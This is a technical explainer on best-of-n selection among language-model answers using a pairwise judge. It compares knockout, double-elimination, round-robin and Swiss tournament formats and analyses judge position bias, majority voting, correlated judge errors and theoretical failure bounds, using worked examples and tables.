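# Knockout, round-robin and Swiss tournaments for picking the best of many AI answers with a pairwise judge

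## Best-of-n selection by comparing answers two at a time

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model. The model attempts the same task n times, and the attempts differ because its sampling is partly random. A selection procedure then returns one of the n answers, called candidates, and discards the rest. Researchers commonly set n between 8 and 128.

Even strong models are much more likely to solve a task when they get several attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) compares the success rate of a single attempt with the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents. The chance of success with five attempts is 13.0 percentage points higher for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 points higher for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. A system can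 achieve that gain only if it can identify a successful attempt.

Picking the best answer is easy on a benchmark, because the benchmark comes with an answer key. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) treats such a key as privileged information wherever a deployed system would have to work without it, as most do. A user who asks for a proof or a travel plan has no key, and one who asks for a program may have no tests that would catch a faulty program.

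Majority voting returns the most common final answer and needs no answer key. But *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that it needs answers that match one another, as numbers do and essays or code patches generally do not. It also fails when the most common answer is wrong. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that gives the correct answer 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 46% of the time. As n grows, the chance that the vote returns the correct answer falls to zero.

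The remaining option is to have a model judge the candidates, either one at a time or two at a time. A judge that reads them one at a time gives each a score, and the highest score wins, but scores from separate calls share no common scale. Singh and colleagues found that models scoring their own solutions in isolation tended to overrate plausible wrong ones. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that similar answers received scores in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, and that rescoring an answer changed its score by about as much as the answers' scores differed. A judge comparing two candidates only has to decide which is better, and it can focus on where they differ. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) tested both methods with the same models and the same five aspects to check, such as logical soundness. On a task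 that asks for a legal last move in a chess game, approving candidates one at a time gave 62% accuracy and comparing them gave 70%. But when they replaced the five aspects in the comparisons with five repeats of a plain "which solution is better?", accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, was 69%, against 78% for approving candidates one at a time by aspect. Comparison also uses more tokens, since every call has to include two solutions.

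### The table of verdicts

A pairwise judge is a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) or a language model that reads two candidate answers and picks the better one. A judge call is one query to the judge about one pair, shown in one order. A match is a contest between two candidates and may take several judge calls.

With n candidates there are n(n−1)/2 possible matches, which is 6 for four candidates, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. The results of all these matches can be pictured in one table, even if a system never plays most of them. *Maps of Tournaments* (Nikolow, Faliszewski and Szufa, 2026) does this for tournaments in general and identifies two extremes. In an ordered table, each player beats everyone ranked below it. In a rock-paper-scissors table, each player beats about half of the others, so none stands out.

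Here is a table for four candidates, in which A is correct and B, C and D are incorrect.

| Candidate | against A | against B | against C | against D | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | – | win | win | loss | 2 |
| B | loss | – | win | win | 2 |
| C | loss | loss | – | win | 1 |
| D | win | loss | loss | – | 1 |

The last column is the Copeland score, the number of opponents a candidate beats when every pair meets. A is the only correct answer, so only its three matches have a right and a wrong result. The judge got two of them right but wrongly preferred D to A.

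Without that single error, the table would be perfectly ordered, with A first and D last, and A would be the Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats every other candidate in a direct match. The error leaves no Condorcet winner and creates two three-way cycles. In one, A beats B, B beats D and D beats A. In the other, A beats C, C beats D and D beats A.

Real judges produce cycles. Guan and Du found no cycle in 89% to 98% of the candidate triples they checked, depending on the judge model and the aspect being judged. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which deals with long answers to open questions, reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Eight candidates make 56 triples, so even a 5% rate means an average of nearly three cycles per table. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work in which cycles were more frequent among items of similar quality. Many cycles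 will be harmless, such as those among three incorrect candidates near the bottom of the table or among three correct ones. The absence of cycles doesn't prove much either, since a judge can rank the candidates consistently and still put an incorrect one first.

It also matters how the judge responds when asked about the same pair again. Let p be the probability that one call about a given pair favours the incorrect candidate. If p is 0.3, the errors are random slips, and taking the majority of five independent calls reduces the error rate to about 16%. If p is 0.7, that majority is wrong about 84% of the time, and adding more calls makes it wrong more often. A wrong verdict that the judge repeats when asked again is a persistent error.

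Buvanesh and colleagues measured how much of the error in ranking answers is bias and how much is variance. If p is the probability of misranking a pair, they treat p² as bias and p(1−p) as variance, which add up to p. At p = 0.3 the parts are 0.09 and 0.21, so most of the error is variance. At p = 0.95 they are about 0.90 and 0.05, so most of it is bias. The researchers had two models rank their own answers in mathematics, code and puzzles, 20 times at each level of compute. Variance generally shrank as compute increased, while bias fell at first and then levelled off. Extrapolating the trend, they estimate that bias makes up 91% to 99% of the error that remains as compute grows. These models were judging their own work, and a preliminary trial with other models as judges suggested that changing the judge can lower the bias. Still, the results suggest that asking the same judge again has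 limited benefit.

### Four tournament formats

A tournament format settles which matches to play and how to pick a winner from the results.

Single elimination, or knockout, places n candidates in a bracket, a tree that fixes who meets whom. The loser of each match is eliminated, until one candidate remains after n−1 matches. Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams (2015) stress in *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* that the winner can depend heavily on where the candidates start in the bracket.

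Double elimination removes a candidate only after its second loss. Candidates that lose once move to a second bracket, and its winner meets the unbeaten candidate in the final.

In a round robin, the judge compares every candidate with every other. The winner is usually the candidate with the highest Copeland score, and the format needs a rule for ties.

A Swiss tournament runs for a fixed number of rounds, often about log₂ n, without eliminating any candidates. Each round pairs candidates with similar records. The candidate with the best final record wins, and Zhang and colleagues break ties by adding up the wins of each candidate's past opponents.

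For eight candidates the four formats take 7 matches, 14 or 15, 28, and 12 respectively.

With the results in the table above, the formats can pick different winners. Four candidates can be paired in three ways in the first round. If A starts against B or C, single elimination returns A, the correct answer. If A starts against D, A is eliminated, B beats C, and B then beats D in the final. A two-round Swiss tournament gives the same winners, because the two first-round winners meet in the second round. Round robin leaves A and B tied on two wins each, and A wins if their direct match is used to break the tie.

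Double elimination can help when the judge makes a random error, but not when it consistently misjudges a particular pair. Suppose again that A starts against D and loses. A drops into the second bracket, beats C there, and meets D again. If the error is persistent, A loses again and B wins the tournament. If the error was random, A has a fair chance of beating D, and then needs only to beat B twice, which it will do according to the table.

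If the one wrong verdict is corrected, A becomes the Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other answer head-to-head. All four formats then pick A regardless of the draw.

### Two ways to end up with a wrong answer

Pass@n is the share of tasks for which at least one of the n candidates is correct. No selection method can exceed it, since selection can return only what the model has already produced. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between pass@n and the success rate a system achieves the "generation-verification gap".

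A final answer can therefore be wrong because the model never sampled a correct candidate, or because it did and the procedure chose another one, which is a selection failure. Guan and Du sorted the results of their single-elimination method along these lines, with 16 candidates per task. The figures below are percentages of tasks, for candidates from OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

| Task set | Correct answer returned | No correct candidate | Selection failure |
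|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 85.3 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| HMMT (harder competition mathematics) | 41.9 | 57.0 | 1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (multiple choice) | 15.3 | 72.0 | 12.7 |
| Chess, legal last move | 72.3 | 19.0 | 8.7 |

The HMMT set has 93 problems, so 1.1% is one problem. A flawless tournament would have gained only that one more correct answer, and 53 problems had no correct candidate. Better selection could gain more on the chess task, where pass@16 is 81.0% and the method returned a correct candidate on about 89% of the tasks that had one. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* recommends reporting this last figure, the conditional selection accuracy, separately from pass@n and the final success rate. The exam questions show why, since the method succeeded on only about 55% of the tasks with a correct candidate, which can't be seen from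 the overall score of 15.3%. The exam result needs some caution, however, because in multiple choice a candidate can pick the right letter by luck, with reasoning that gives a judge no cause to prefer it.

Selection failures tend to account for more of the loss as n grows. Buvanesh and colleagues ran the Swiss-style method of Singh and colleagues on growing pools of candidates and found that the gap between pass@n and the accuracy after selection kept widening. Their own method, which scores candidates in random groups of four, also stalled on average 14.3 points below pass@n with 128 candidates. More sampling does not always fix the other kind of failure, in which no candidate is correct. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), 57% of the tasks in LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, still had no correct candidate after 500 attempts.

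A tournament format cannot help when no candidate is correct, and it cannot fix every selection failure when one is. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* reports a similar limit for choosing programs with model-written tests. CodeT, a rule for turning test results into a choice, fell 4.3 to 7.7 points short of the best possible use of the same results. No rule could have recovered a further 5.4 to 18.6 points, because the tests did not separate the correct programs from the incorrect ones. The verdicts of a pairwise judge have the same limit. If the judge consistently prefers one incorrect candidate to all the others, that candidate is the Condorcet winner and all four formats will return it.

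So the formats can pick different winners only when no candidate beats all the others, or when the judge's verdicts change from one call to the next. Even then, the different winners may all be correct, and the choice between them makes no difference to the user. Early results disagree about how much the format matters. Guan and Du found only small differences between formats when choosing final answers, while Zhang and colleagues found larger ones when using tournament rankings to train a model. The question to settle is when changing the format, with the same candidates and judge, changes the answer returned.

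## How one comparison is made and how often it is right

A match can be a single judge call, but the result may then depend on which candidate the judge read first or on the randomness of its sampling. Guan and Du therefore use ten calls for each match. Five judges, each with a different criterion, read the pair in both orders, and their votes decide the winner.

### What the judge reads and returns

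The prompt gives the judge the question, the full text of both solutions and one instruction on what to compare, such as which solution has fewer calculation mistakes. It contains no reference answer. The judge reasons in writing and ends with a fixed line that names solution A, solution B or no preference.

One of Guan and Du's examples is an HMMT problem: in how many ways can the numbers 1 to 7 be placed around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, if rotations count as different? In both solutions, 7 can only be next to 1 and 2, and each order of those neighbours leaves four ways to fill the remaining places. One solution adds these up and answers 8. The other also multiplies by the seven possible positions of the 7 and answers 56, which is correct. Four judges prefer the correct solution. The fifth, which checks the handling of units, has no preference.

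Guan and Du allow a vote of "no preference" because both candidates may be right or both wrong, and forcing a choice would then add noise. An abstention counts for neither side, so two votes to one can settle a match. A coin flip decides ties, and it can only do harm when exactly one candidate is correct.

Other judges return ratings. Singh and colleagues ask for two ratings from 1 to 10 in the same call and use the gap between them as a measure of confidence. Each result is weighted by the gap divided by 9, with a small minimum so that near-ties still count. Equal ratings count as half a win for each side. If a candidate wins one match 9 to 3 and loses another 5 to 6, the weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so its weighted win rate is 0.86, compared with 0.5 under a plain count. Weighting helps if verdicts with wide gaps tend to be correct, but a judge that misses a plausible mistake may also rate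 the wrong answer much higher. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) also collects two scores per call, and evaluates each answer by its average score across the tournament.

### Showing the pair in both orders

Many judges favour a candidate because of its place in the prompt. The direction of this position bias varies, even for a single judge. In Guan and Du's experiments, GPT-5-mini chose the first of two solutions by GPT-5.2 in 32% to 36% of calls. When it compared HMMT solutions by Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, it chose the first in 68% of calls.

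Other experiments also show that the favoured position varies. In *BayesJudge* (2026), when the order of two summaries affected the judge's choice, GPT-4o-mini picked the second summary 83% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 picked it 87% of the time. But when GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of answers to 29 mixed tasks in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), the first answer won the majority on 21 of them. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, found that most of its eight judges leaned towards the second version. Llama-4-Maverick leaned towards the first, and only GPT-5.4 showed no clear leaning in either test condition.

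A fixed bonus for one position can't correct a bias that changes direction. *DIAL* (2026) instead estimates the order effect statistically, separately from answer quality. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the bias tends to be strongest when two answers are close in quality. Candidates from one model are often close in quality.

The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the candidates. If both calls pick the same candidate, it gets the judge's vote. If they pick different ones, Guan and Du assign the vote at random, while *Open Rubric System* (2026) declares a tie.

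Assigning the vote at random when the two calls conflict is fair to both positions, but it doesn't make the judge more accurate. Suppose a call picks the correct candidate 60% of the time when that candidate comes first and 80% of the time when it comes second. If the two calls are independent, both are right 48% of the time and they conflict 44% of the time. The random vote picks the correct candidate in half of the conflicts, so the total is 48% + 22% = 70%. This is the average of 60% and 80%, even if the calls are not independent. One call in a randomly chosen order would also be right 70% of the time, with half as many calls.

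The second call adds accuracy only if the system uses the conflict. With five independent judges of this kind, match accuracy is about 84% if each conflict becomes a random vote. It rises to about 91% if each conflict counts as an abstention, because the judges with a stable preference then decide the match. Real judges share errors, so the difference would probably be smaller.

Swapping the order also helps little when the position bias is very strong. A judge that always picked the second candidate would give conflicting verdicts on every pair. In *PSYCHEPASS*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in a pilot on long counselling dialogues that swapping alone did not remove the bias. They cut each dialogue into stages and interleaved them in the prompt in the order A's first, B's first, B's second, A's second.

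### Taking a majority of several calls

A system can also ask the judge the same question several times and take the majority answer. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) does this for each comparison in a knockout or a round robin.

Let *a* be the probability that one call picks the correct candidate, and assume that the calls are independent. With three calls, the correct candidate wins if all three are right, which has probability a³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3a²(1−a). At a = 0.7 the match accuracy q is 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. For any odd number of calls K, the formula is

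q = Σ C(K, j) aʲ (1−a)ᴷ⁻ʲ, with j running from (K+1)/2 to K,

where C(K, j) is the number of ways to choose which j calls are right.

If a coin flip breaks ties, an even number of judge calls is no more accurate than one fewer call. Two independent calls that are each right 70% of the time are both right 49% of the time and split 42% of the time. The coin flip settles half of the splits correctly, so the match accuracy is 49% + 21% = 70%, the same as for one call. Four calls give 78.4%, the same as three.

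This is because a last, even-numbered call can change the result only when it turns a one-vote lead into a tie. Let K = 2m. The chance that the correct candidate leads by one and the last call is wrong is C(2m−1, m) aᵐ(1−a)ᵐ. The chance that the incorrect candidate leads by one and the last call is right is the same. Breaking the tie with a coin flip changes the result from right to wrong in half of the first cases and from wrong to right in half of the second, so the two effects cancel.

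A majority vote ignores how strongly the judge preferred one answer. If the judge returns ratings, a system can average them instead. *PaTaRM* (2025) reports sharper gains from averaging and steadier gains from majority voting.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

The formula assumes that every pair is equally hard for the judge. But a judge that is right in 70% of calls overall may be very reliable on some pairs and usually wrong on others. The table gives the match accuracy for three hypothetical judges, each right in 70% of single calls.

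| Calls per match | 0.70 on every pair | 0.95 on half the pairs, 0.45 on the rest | Always right on 70% of pairs, always wrong on 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.703 | 0.700 |
| 9 | 0.901 | 0.689 | 0.700 |

The judge in the last column makes only persistent errors, so repeating the calls does not change its accuracy. The judge in the middle column becomes slightly more accurate with three calls, then less accurate with more calls as the majority vote converges on the wrong candidate in half of the pairs. With enough calls, its accuracy would fall to 0.5.

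Measurements of real judges look more like the last two columns than the first. *IRPM* (2026) reports that a pairwise judge built on Qwen3-8B was 73.5% accurate with four votes, 74.9% with eight and 75.1% with sixteen. If all pairs were equally hard and the calls were independent, its accuracy would reach about 90% with sixteen votes.

Judges that read one solution at a time also stop improving as votes are added. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) measured what share of incorrect mathematical solutions a vote could reject while rejecting at most 5% of correct ones. For one model, going from 16 votes to 64 lowered that share from 41.4% to 39.7% on one problem set and left it at 35.6% on another.

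*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a judge's score rose and then fell as votes were added, as in the middle column. The judges decided whether a coding agent's work met a single yes-or-no requirement. For GPT-OSS-120B, three votes raised the score by 0.6 points over a single vote, and nine votes lowered it by 3.6. This model was wrong in most of its nine runs on about a fifth of the requirements. On these, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time, and a majority of five votes was right only 4.4% of the time. The other five models gained 0.6 to 4.0 points from nine votes, with most of the improvement coming from the first three to five votes.

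*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested how often judges change their verdicts by running the same comparisons ten times, with the judges' sampling randomness set to its minimum. About 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts differed from its usual verdict on the same comparison. These all came from roughly one comparison in eight, and on the rest the judge gave the same verdict every time. Repeating a comparison can correct an error only if the judge's verdict on it varies.

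Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times at a normal level of randomness, with two small OpenAI models as judges. The average flip rate was 13.6%, but the median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of close comparisons produced most of the flips. On average, it took eleven calls to match the judge's own 50-call majority verdict with 95% probability, and that verdict can still be wrong.

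A judge may be consistent across reruns and still be biased. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13% of its verdicts when Ayyagari reran Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. But in *BayesJudge*, when its verdict depended on the order of the two summaries, it almost always favoured the second, so repeating its calls in one order would mostly repeat that bias.

Using different models as judges helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation ρ between judges' errors and used it to convert a panel of m judges into an equivalent number of independent judges, m / (1 + (m−1)ρ). Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

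The correlation was higher among stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right on 92% of 400 pairs on average, and their majority was right on 93.3%. The majority of three independent judges with 92% accuracy would have been right on 98%. On a set of safety comparisons, their average was 71% and their majority was right on 68%. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found clearer evidence of shared errors in a labelling task, where all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%). Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

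### Five judges with different criteria

Guan and Du vary the question they ask the judge instead of the model. Their candidates come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B, usually eight per task. The judges are smaller models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging Gemini's solutions and GPT-5-mini judging the others. The five criteria for competition mathematics are units, overall clarity, mistakes, domain knowledge and edge cases. For other tasks, they replace some of these with criteria such as logical soundness and factual accuracy.

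The next table shows the match accuracy of the five-judge vote, as a percentage of matches between a correct and an incorrect candidate.

| Task set | Candidates from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Candidates from GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 89.5 | 85.6 |
| HMMT | 85.2 | 82.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 83.7 | 78.4 |
| Chess, legal last move | 92.3 | 87.9 |

Depending on the judge, 89% to 98% of candidate triples had no cycle. With coin-flip verdicts the figure would be 75%, because two of the eight possible outcomes of three flips are cycles. Even the least consistent judge was well above chance.

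To test whether the criteria mattered, Guan and Du ran the same tournaments with a generic question, "which solution is better?". They asked it either once or five times per match and still swapped the order of the answers. The figures are the percentages of tasks on which the tournament returned a correct answer, for candidates from GPT-5.2.

| Task set | One generic judgment | Five generic judgments | Five criteria |
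|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 66.67 | 69.33 | 82.67 |
| HMMT | 27.96 | 31.18 | 39.78 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 10.33 | 11.00 | 15.00 |
| Chess, legal last move | 59.33 | 61.67 | 70.00 |

On the 150 AIME problems, asking the generic question five times instead of once gained four correct answers. Replacing the five repeats with five criteria gained another twenty.

The generic judge was weak on the chess tasks. A randomly chosen candidate was correct on 57.33% of them, and a perfect selector would have reached 80%, a possible gain of about 23 percentage points. One generic judgment gained 2 of those points, five generic judgments gained 4, and judging on the five criteria gained 13.

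Guan and Du attribute most of the benefit to the diversity of the criteria, which makes the judges less likely to err together. Accuracy rose with the number of judges on every task set, but some of the criteria may simply be better prompts. For example, an instruction to look for mistakes may work better than a request for the better solution, even with one judge. The ablation doesn't include a run that repeats a single good criterion five times, which would separate the two explanations.

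Hossain and colleagues give some reason to doubt that diverse prompts help. They made ten judges by giving each of five models two prompt styles. On RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences, judges with different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges with the same style. However, the two styles differed in how the judge reached its verdict, whereas Guan and Du's criteria differ in which parts of a solution the judge examines.

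### Accuracy on the pairs that matter

A judge can agree well with reference ratings overall and still choose badly among the answers to one prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the answer with the highest score achieved 21% of the gain that perfect selection would bring over a random choice.

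Most of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts. Some prompts received better answers than others from every model, and the judge's scores reflected this, but that does not help in choosing among answers to one prompt. The scores were also coarse, so about two thirds of the pairs were tied.

When a model scored the answers in 7,000 pairs separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied. When the same model compared the answers directly, it declared a tie in 3.9%. Direct comparison also raised the share of the possible gain that was achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 very easy pairs inflate both figures. The accuracy of the comparisons rose with the difference in quality between the answers, from 66.3% for the smallest differences to 94.1% for the largest.

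A reported match accuracy therefore depends on the mix of pairs the judge compared. When Landesberg added deliberately unhelpful answers to the scoring test, the same judge's agreement with the reference on which answer was better rose from 67.6% to 88.2%. Guan and Du's match accuracies are more informative for best-of-n selection because they come from comparing solutions by the same model to the same task.

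Better verdicts on isolated pairs do not guarantee a better choice among several candidates. In a smaller test, Landesberg had judges compare all six pairs among four answers, with one call per pair. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 12.3% of the possible gain this way, against 26.2% when it scored the answers separately. For GPT-5 the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. Comparing pairs also used about twice as many tokens with both models. The samples were small, with 100 prompts for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5.

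## Single and double elimination

Single elimination needs the fewest matches of the four formats, n−1 for n candidates. Double elimination needs about twice as many and removes a candidate only after its second loss.

### The bracket, round by round

The algorithm puts the candidates in random order, pairs neighbours, plays the matches, drops the losers and repeats with the winners until one remains. Eight candidates need three rounds, with four, two and one matches, and 64 candidates need six rounds. The matches within a round don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time, but each round has to wait for the one before it.

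Language-model researchers were using this format by 2023. In *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a single model, SELF-JUDGE, both to write responses and to choose the better of two. The trained model could then sample n responses and judge a tournament among them. Lee and colleagues chose a tournament because the number of comparisons grows in proportion to n, while comparing every pair grows with n². They credit the idea to two 2023 papers on training from preferences, one by Zhao and colleagues and one by Liu and colleagues.

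If n is not a power of two, some round will have an odd number of candidates, and one of them gets a bye, meaning it advances without playing. Guan and Du, who tried every pool size up to 16, give the last candidate a bye in the first round. *Knockout LLM Assessment* advances the unmatched answer in any round that has one.

Byes favour the candidates that get them, though they don't change the total number of matches. Suppose nine candidates keep their order throughout and the last one sits out whenever the number is odd. The rounds then have nine, five, three and two candidates, so the ninth candidate goes straight to the final. If the best candidate wins each of its matches with probability 0.9, it wins the tournament 90% of the time from the ninth position and 66% of the time (0.9⁴) from any other. Drawing new pairs at random in each round gives every remaining candidate the same chance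 of a bye. Another solution, common in sport, is to give all the byes in the first round. Nine candidates then start with one match and seven byes, and the winner plays either three or four matches in total.

Some systems change how the bracket ends or whom it eliminates. In *GRACE* (2026), several agents write programs to answer a question about a data table. The bracket stops when two programs remain, after n−2 judge calls, and a final checker reads both programs and a preview of their results. If the agents have to try again, each eliminated agent receives the critique from the match it lost.

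*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) describes a tournament among machine-learning programs in which a close match eliminates neither program. The judge, ForeCritic, gives each program a probability of being the better one, and the loser drops out only if the winner's probability is at least 0.7. If a whole round passes without an elimination, the remaining program with the highest total probability wins. On 91 pairs of new programs, each judged in both orders, 70% of ForeCritic's verdicts were right. About half of the verdicts reached the threshold, and 80% of those were right, compared with 61% of the rest. A rule like this could prevent some selection failures, since a narrow vote that went the wrong way was one of the two recurring causes Guan and Du found when they inspected theirs. The other was an early match between a correct candidate and a strong opponent.

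### When a bracket is guaranteed to work

Chen and colleagues, who first posted their analysis in 2024 and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, proved that a bracket's failure rate can be made as low as one likes under two assumptions. They consider a randomly drawn bracket in which the majority of K independent judge calls settles each match. The assumptions concern one particular task, not a benchmark as a whole:

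- The model writes a correct solution with probability at least p_gen, which is above zero.
- For every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, a single judge call picks the correct one with probability at least p_comp, which is above 0.5.

The probability that the tournament returns an incorrect answer is then at most

(1 − p_gen)ⁿ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ · exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²).

Here ⌈log₂ n⌉, the base-2 logarithm of n rounded up, is the number of rounds. The first term is the largest possible chance that none of the n candidates is correct, and the second term limits the chance of a selection failure.

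The second term comes from following any correct candidate's path to the top of the bracket. When the candidate meets an incorrect one, the majority of K calls is wrong with probability at most exp(−2K(p_comp − 0.5)²), by Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value. If it meets another correct candidate, the argument continues with whichever wins. The path has at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ matches, and the chance that at least one goes wrong is no more than the sum of their separate chances.

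For example, if p_gen = 0.3 and p_comp = 0.7, the formula guarantees a failure rate below 1% with 18 candidates and 87 calls per match. If p_comp is only 0.55, the same guarantee takes about 1,380 calls per match. The bound is conservative, so fewer calls would be enough in practice, but the number it requires quadruples each time the judge's margin over random guessing (0.5) halves.

### Adding candidates without adding calls

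Chen and colleagues also show that, under the same assumptions, the failure rate goes to zero as n grows with K fixed. Let p be the probability that a candidate entering a round is correct, and let q be the match accuracy after K calls. The two candidates in a match come from separate parts of the bracket, so each is correct independently of the other.

The winner is certain to be correct if both candidates are, which has probability p². Exactly one of them is correct with probability 2p(1−p), and that one wins with probability q. The probability that the winner is correct is therefore

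p′ = p² + 2p(1−p)q.

Since p(1−p) equals p − p², and p² equals p − (p − p²), this becomes

p′ = p + (2q − 1)(p − p²).

If q is only a minimum for the match accuracy, p′ is at least this large. The factor 2q − 1 is the difference between the rates of right and wrong verdicts, and is zero for a judge that guesses. The factor p − p² is largest when half the candidates are correct. It is small when nearly all are correct or nearly all are incorrect, because few matches then pair a correct candidate with an incorrect one.

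With p = 0.3 and q = 0.8, the first round gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.426. Putting 0.426 back into the formula gives 0.573 for the second round. A third round completes a bracket of eight, which returns a correct answer 72.0% of the time, while at least one of the eight candidates is correct 94.2% of the time. The table continues the calculation.

| Candidates | Correct answer returned | At least one correct candidate (pass@n) | Selection failures |
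|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.426 | 0.510 | 0.084 |
| 4 | 0.573 | 0.760 | 0.187 |
| 8 | 0.720 | 0.942 | 0.223 |
| 16 | 0.841 | 0.997 | 0.156 |
| 32 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.079 |
| 64 | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.035 |

The selection failure rate rises up to eight candidates and then falls. Once most of the survivors are correct, each doubling of n multiplies the failure rate by roughly 2(1−q), which is 0.4 here. The failure rate therefore falls as a power of n, which is slower than the exponential fall that Chen and colleagues prove when n and K grow together.

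With a bad judge, a knockout can do worse than picking a candidate at random, which needs no judge calls. If q is 0.4 instead of 0.8, the recursion shows the probability of a correct answer falling from 0.300 to 0.185 over three rounds.

Buvanesh and colleagues found that the gap to pass@n can keep widening with real judges. One likely reason is that a real judge is more accurate on some pairs than on others.

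### Better than chance on every pair

The second assumption requires the judge to do better than a coin flip on every possible pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. Most judges do better than a coin flip on average, but even a high average doesn't ensure that they do so on every pair. Chen and colleagues themselves call the requirement "somewhat restricted and non-robust".

A model might write a particular incorrect solution, X, in 1% of its attempts, and X might look so convincing that the judge prefers it to every other solution, correct or not. X then wins every tournament it enters. It appears in about 8% of pools of eight candidates and 47% of pools of 64, so sampling more candidates makes this failure more common, and extra judge calls don't help. The problem would barely affect the judge's average accuracy, because X is in so few of the pairs.

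The assumption is more plausible for reasoning tasks than for factual questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that a judge gains information from seeing two chains of reasoning side by side. On a factual question, the judge may not know the relevant fact, and its accuracy could be close to 0.5 or lower.

They also suggest dividing the calls in each match between two models. Suppose there are two problems, and each model is right 70% of the time on a different one and guesses on the other. Used alone, either model meets the assumption on only one problem. If each call goes to one of the two models at random, the answers are right 60% of the time on both problems, so the assumption holds for both. But if one model is right 70% of the time on a pair and the other only 20%, the mixture is right 45% of the time, and adding calls makes the match less accurate.

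A bracket can still succeed when the assumption fails, because the misjudged pair may never meet. Chen and colleagues also analyse a league, which ranks candidates by their average win rate and can tolerate some misjudged pairs.

### One correct candidate or several

A lone correct candidate has to win every match. In a bracket of eight that takes three wins, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if the match accuracy is 0.8. With more correct candidates, the judge can wrongly eliminate one and another can still win. The next table gives the probability of a correct winner in a randomly drawn bracket of eight.

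| Correct candidates among the eight | Probability of a correct winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 |
| 2 | 0.741 |
| 3 | 0.857 |
| 4 | 0.920 |

With two correct candidates, the probability that one of them wins the tournament also depends on the draw. It is 0.778 if they start in opposite halves of the bracket. If they meet in the first round, one is eliminated immediately, and the probability falls to 0.64.

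In the earlier example, where each candidate is correct with probability 0.3, about 20% of pools have exactly one correct candidate. These pools account for 43% of the selection failures. Better selection would therefore help most on tasks that the model can solve but rarely does.

Guan and Du found that redrawing the bracket at random changed their overall scores little, which they attribute to the number of problems with several correct candidates. In one of their AIME examples, two of the eight candidates were correct and both reached the final. A lone correct candidate can also win. In a chess example that asked for a legal square for a black rook on h7, one candidate correctly answered h8 and the other seven were wrong. The correct candidate's first opponent answered h5, overlooking a black pawn in the way on h6, and all five judges noticed the error. The correct candidate went on to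 win the tournament.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* proves that the best of 2ᵐ candidates wins a knockout bracket with probability pᵐ if it wins each match with probability p, whatever happened in earlier rounds. According to the paper, p refers to the opponents this candidate actually meets, so the average over all pairs may be misleading. For GPT-5.2's chess answers, the average match accuracy was 87.9%, which would give the best of eight candidates a probability of 0.879³, or about 68%, of winning all three matches. That estimate is likely to be too high, because opponents in later rounds have already won matches, and an incorrect solution that has done so is probably more convincing than most.

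### Keeping a current best

A simpler procedure also uses n−1 matches. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, shuffle the candidates, then match the first against the second, the winner against the third, and so on to the end of the list.

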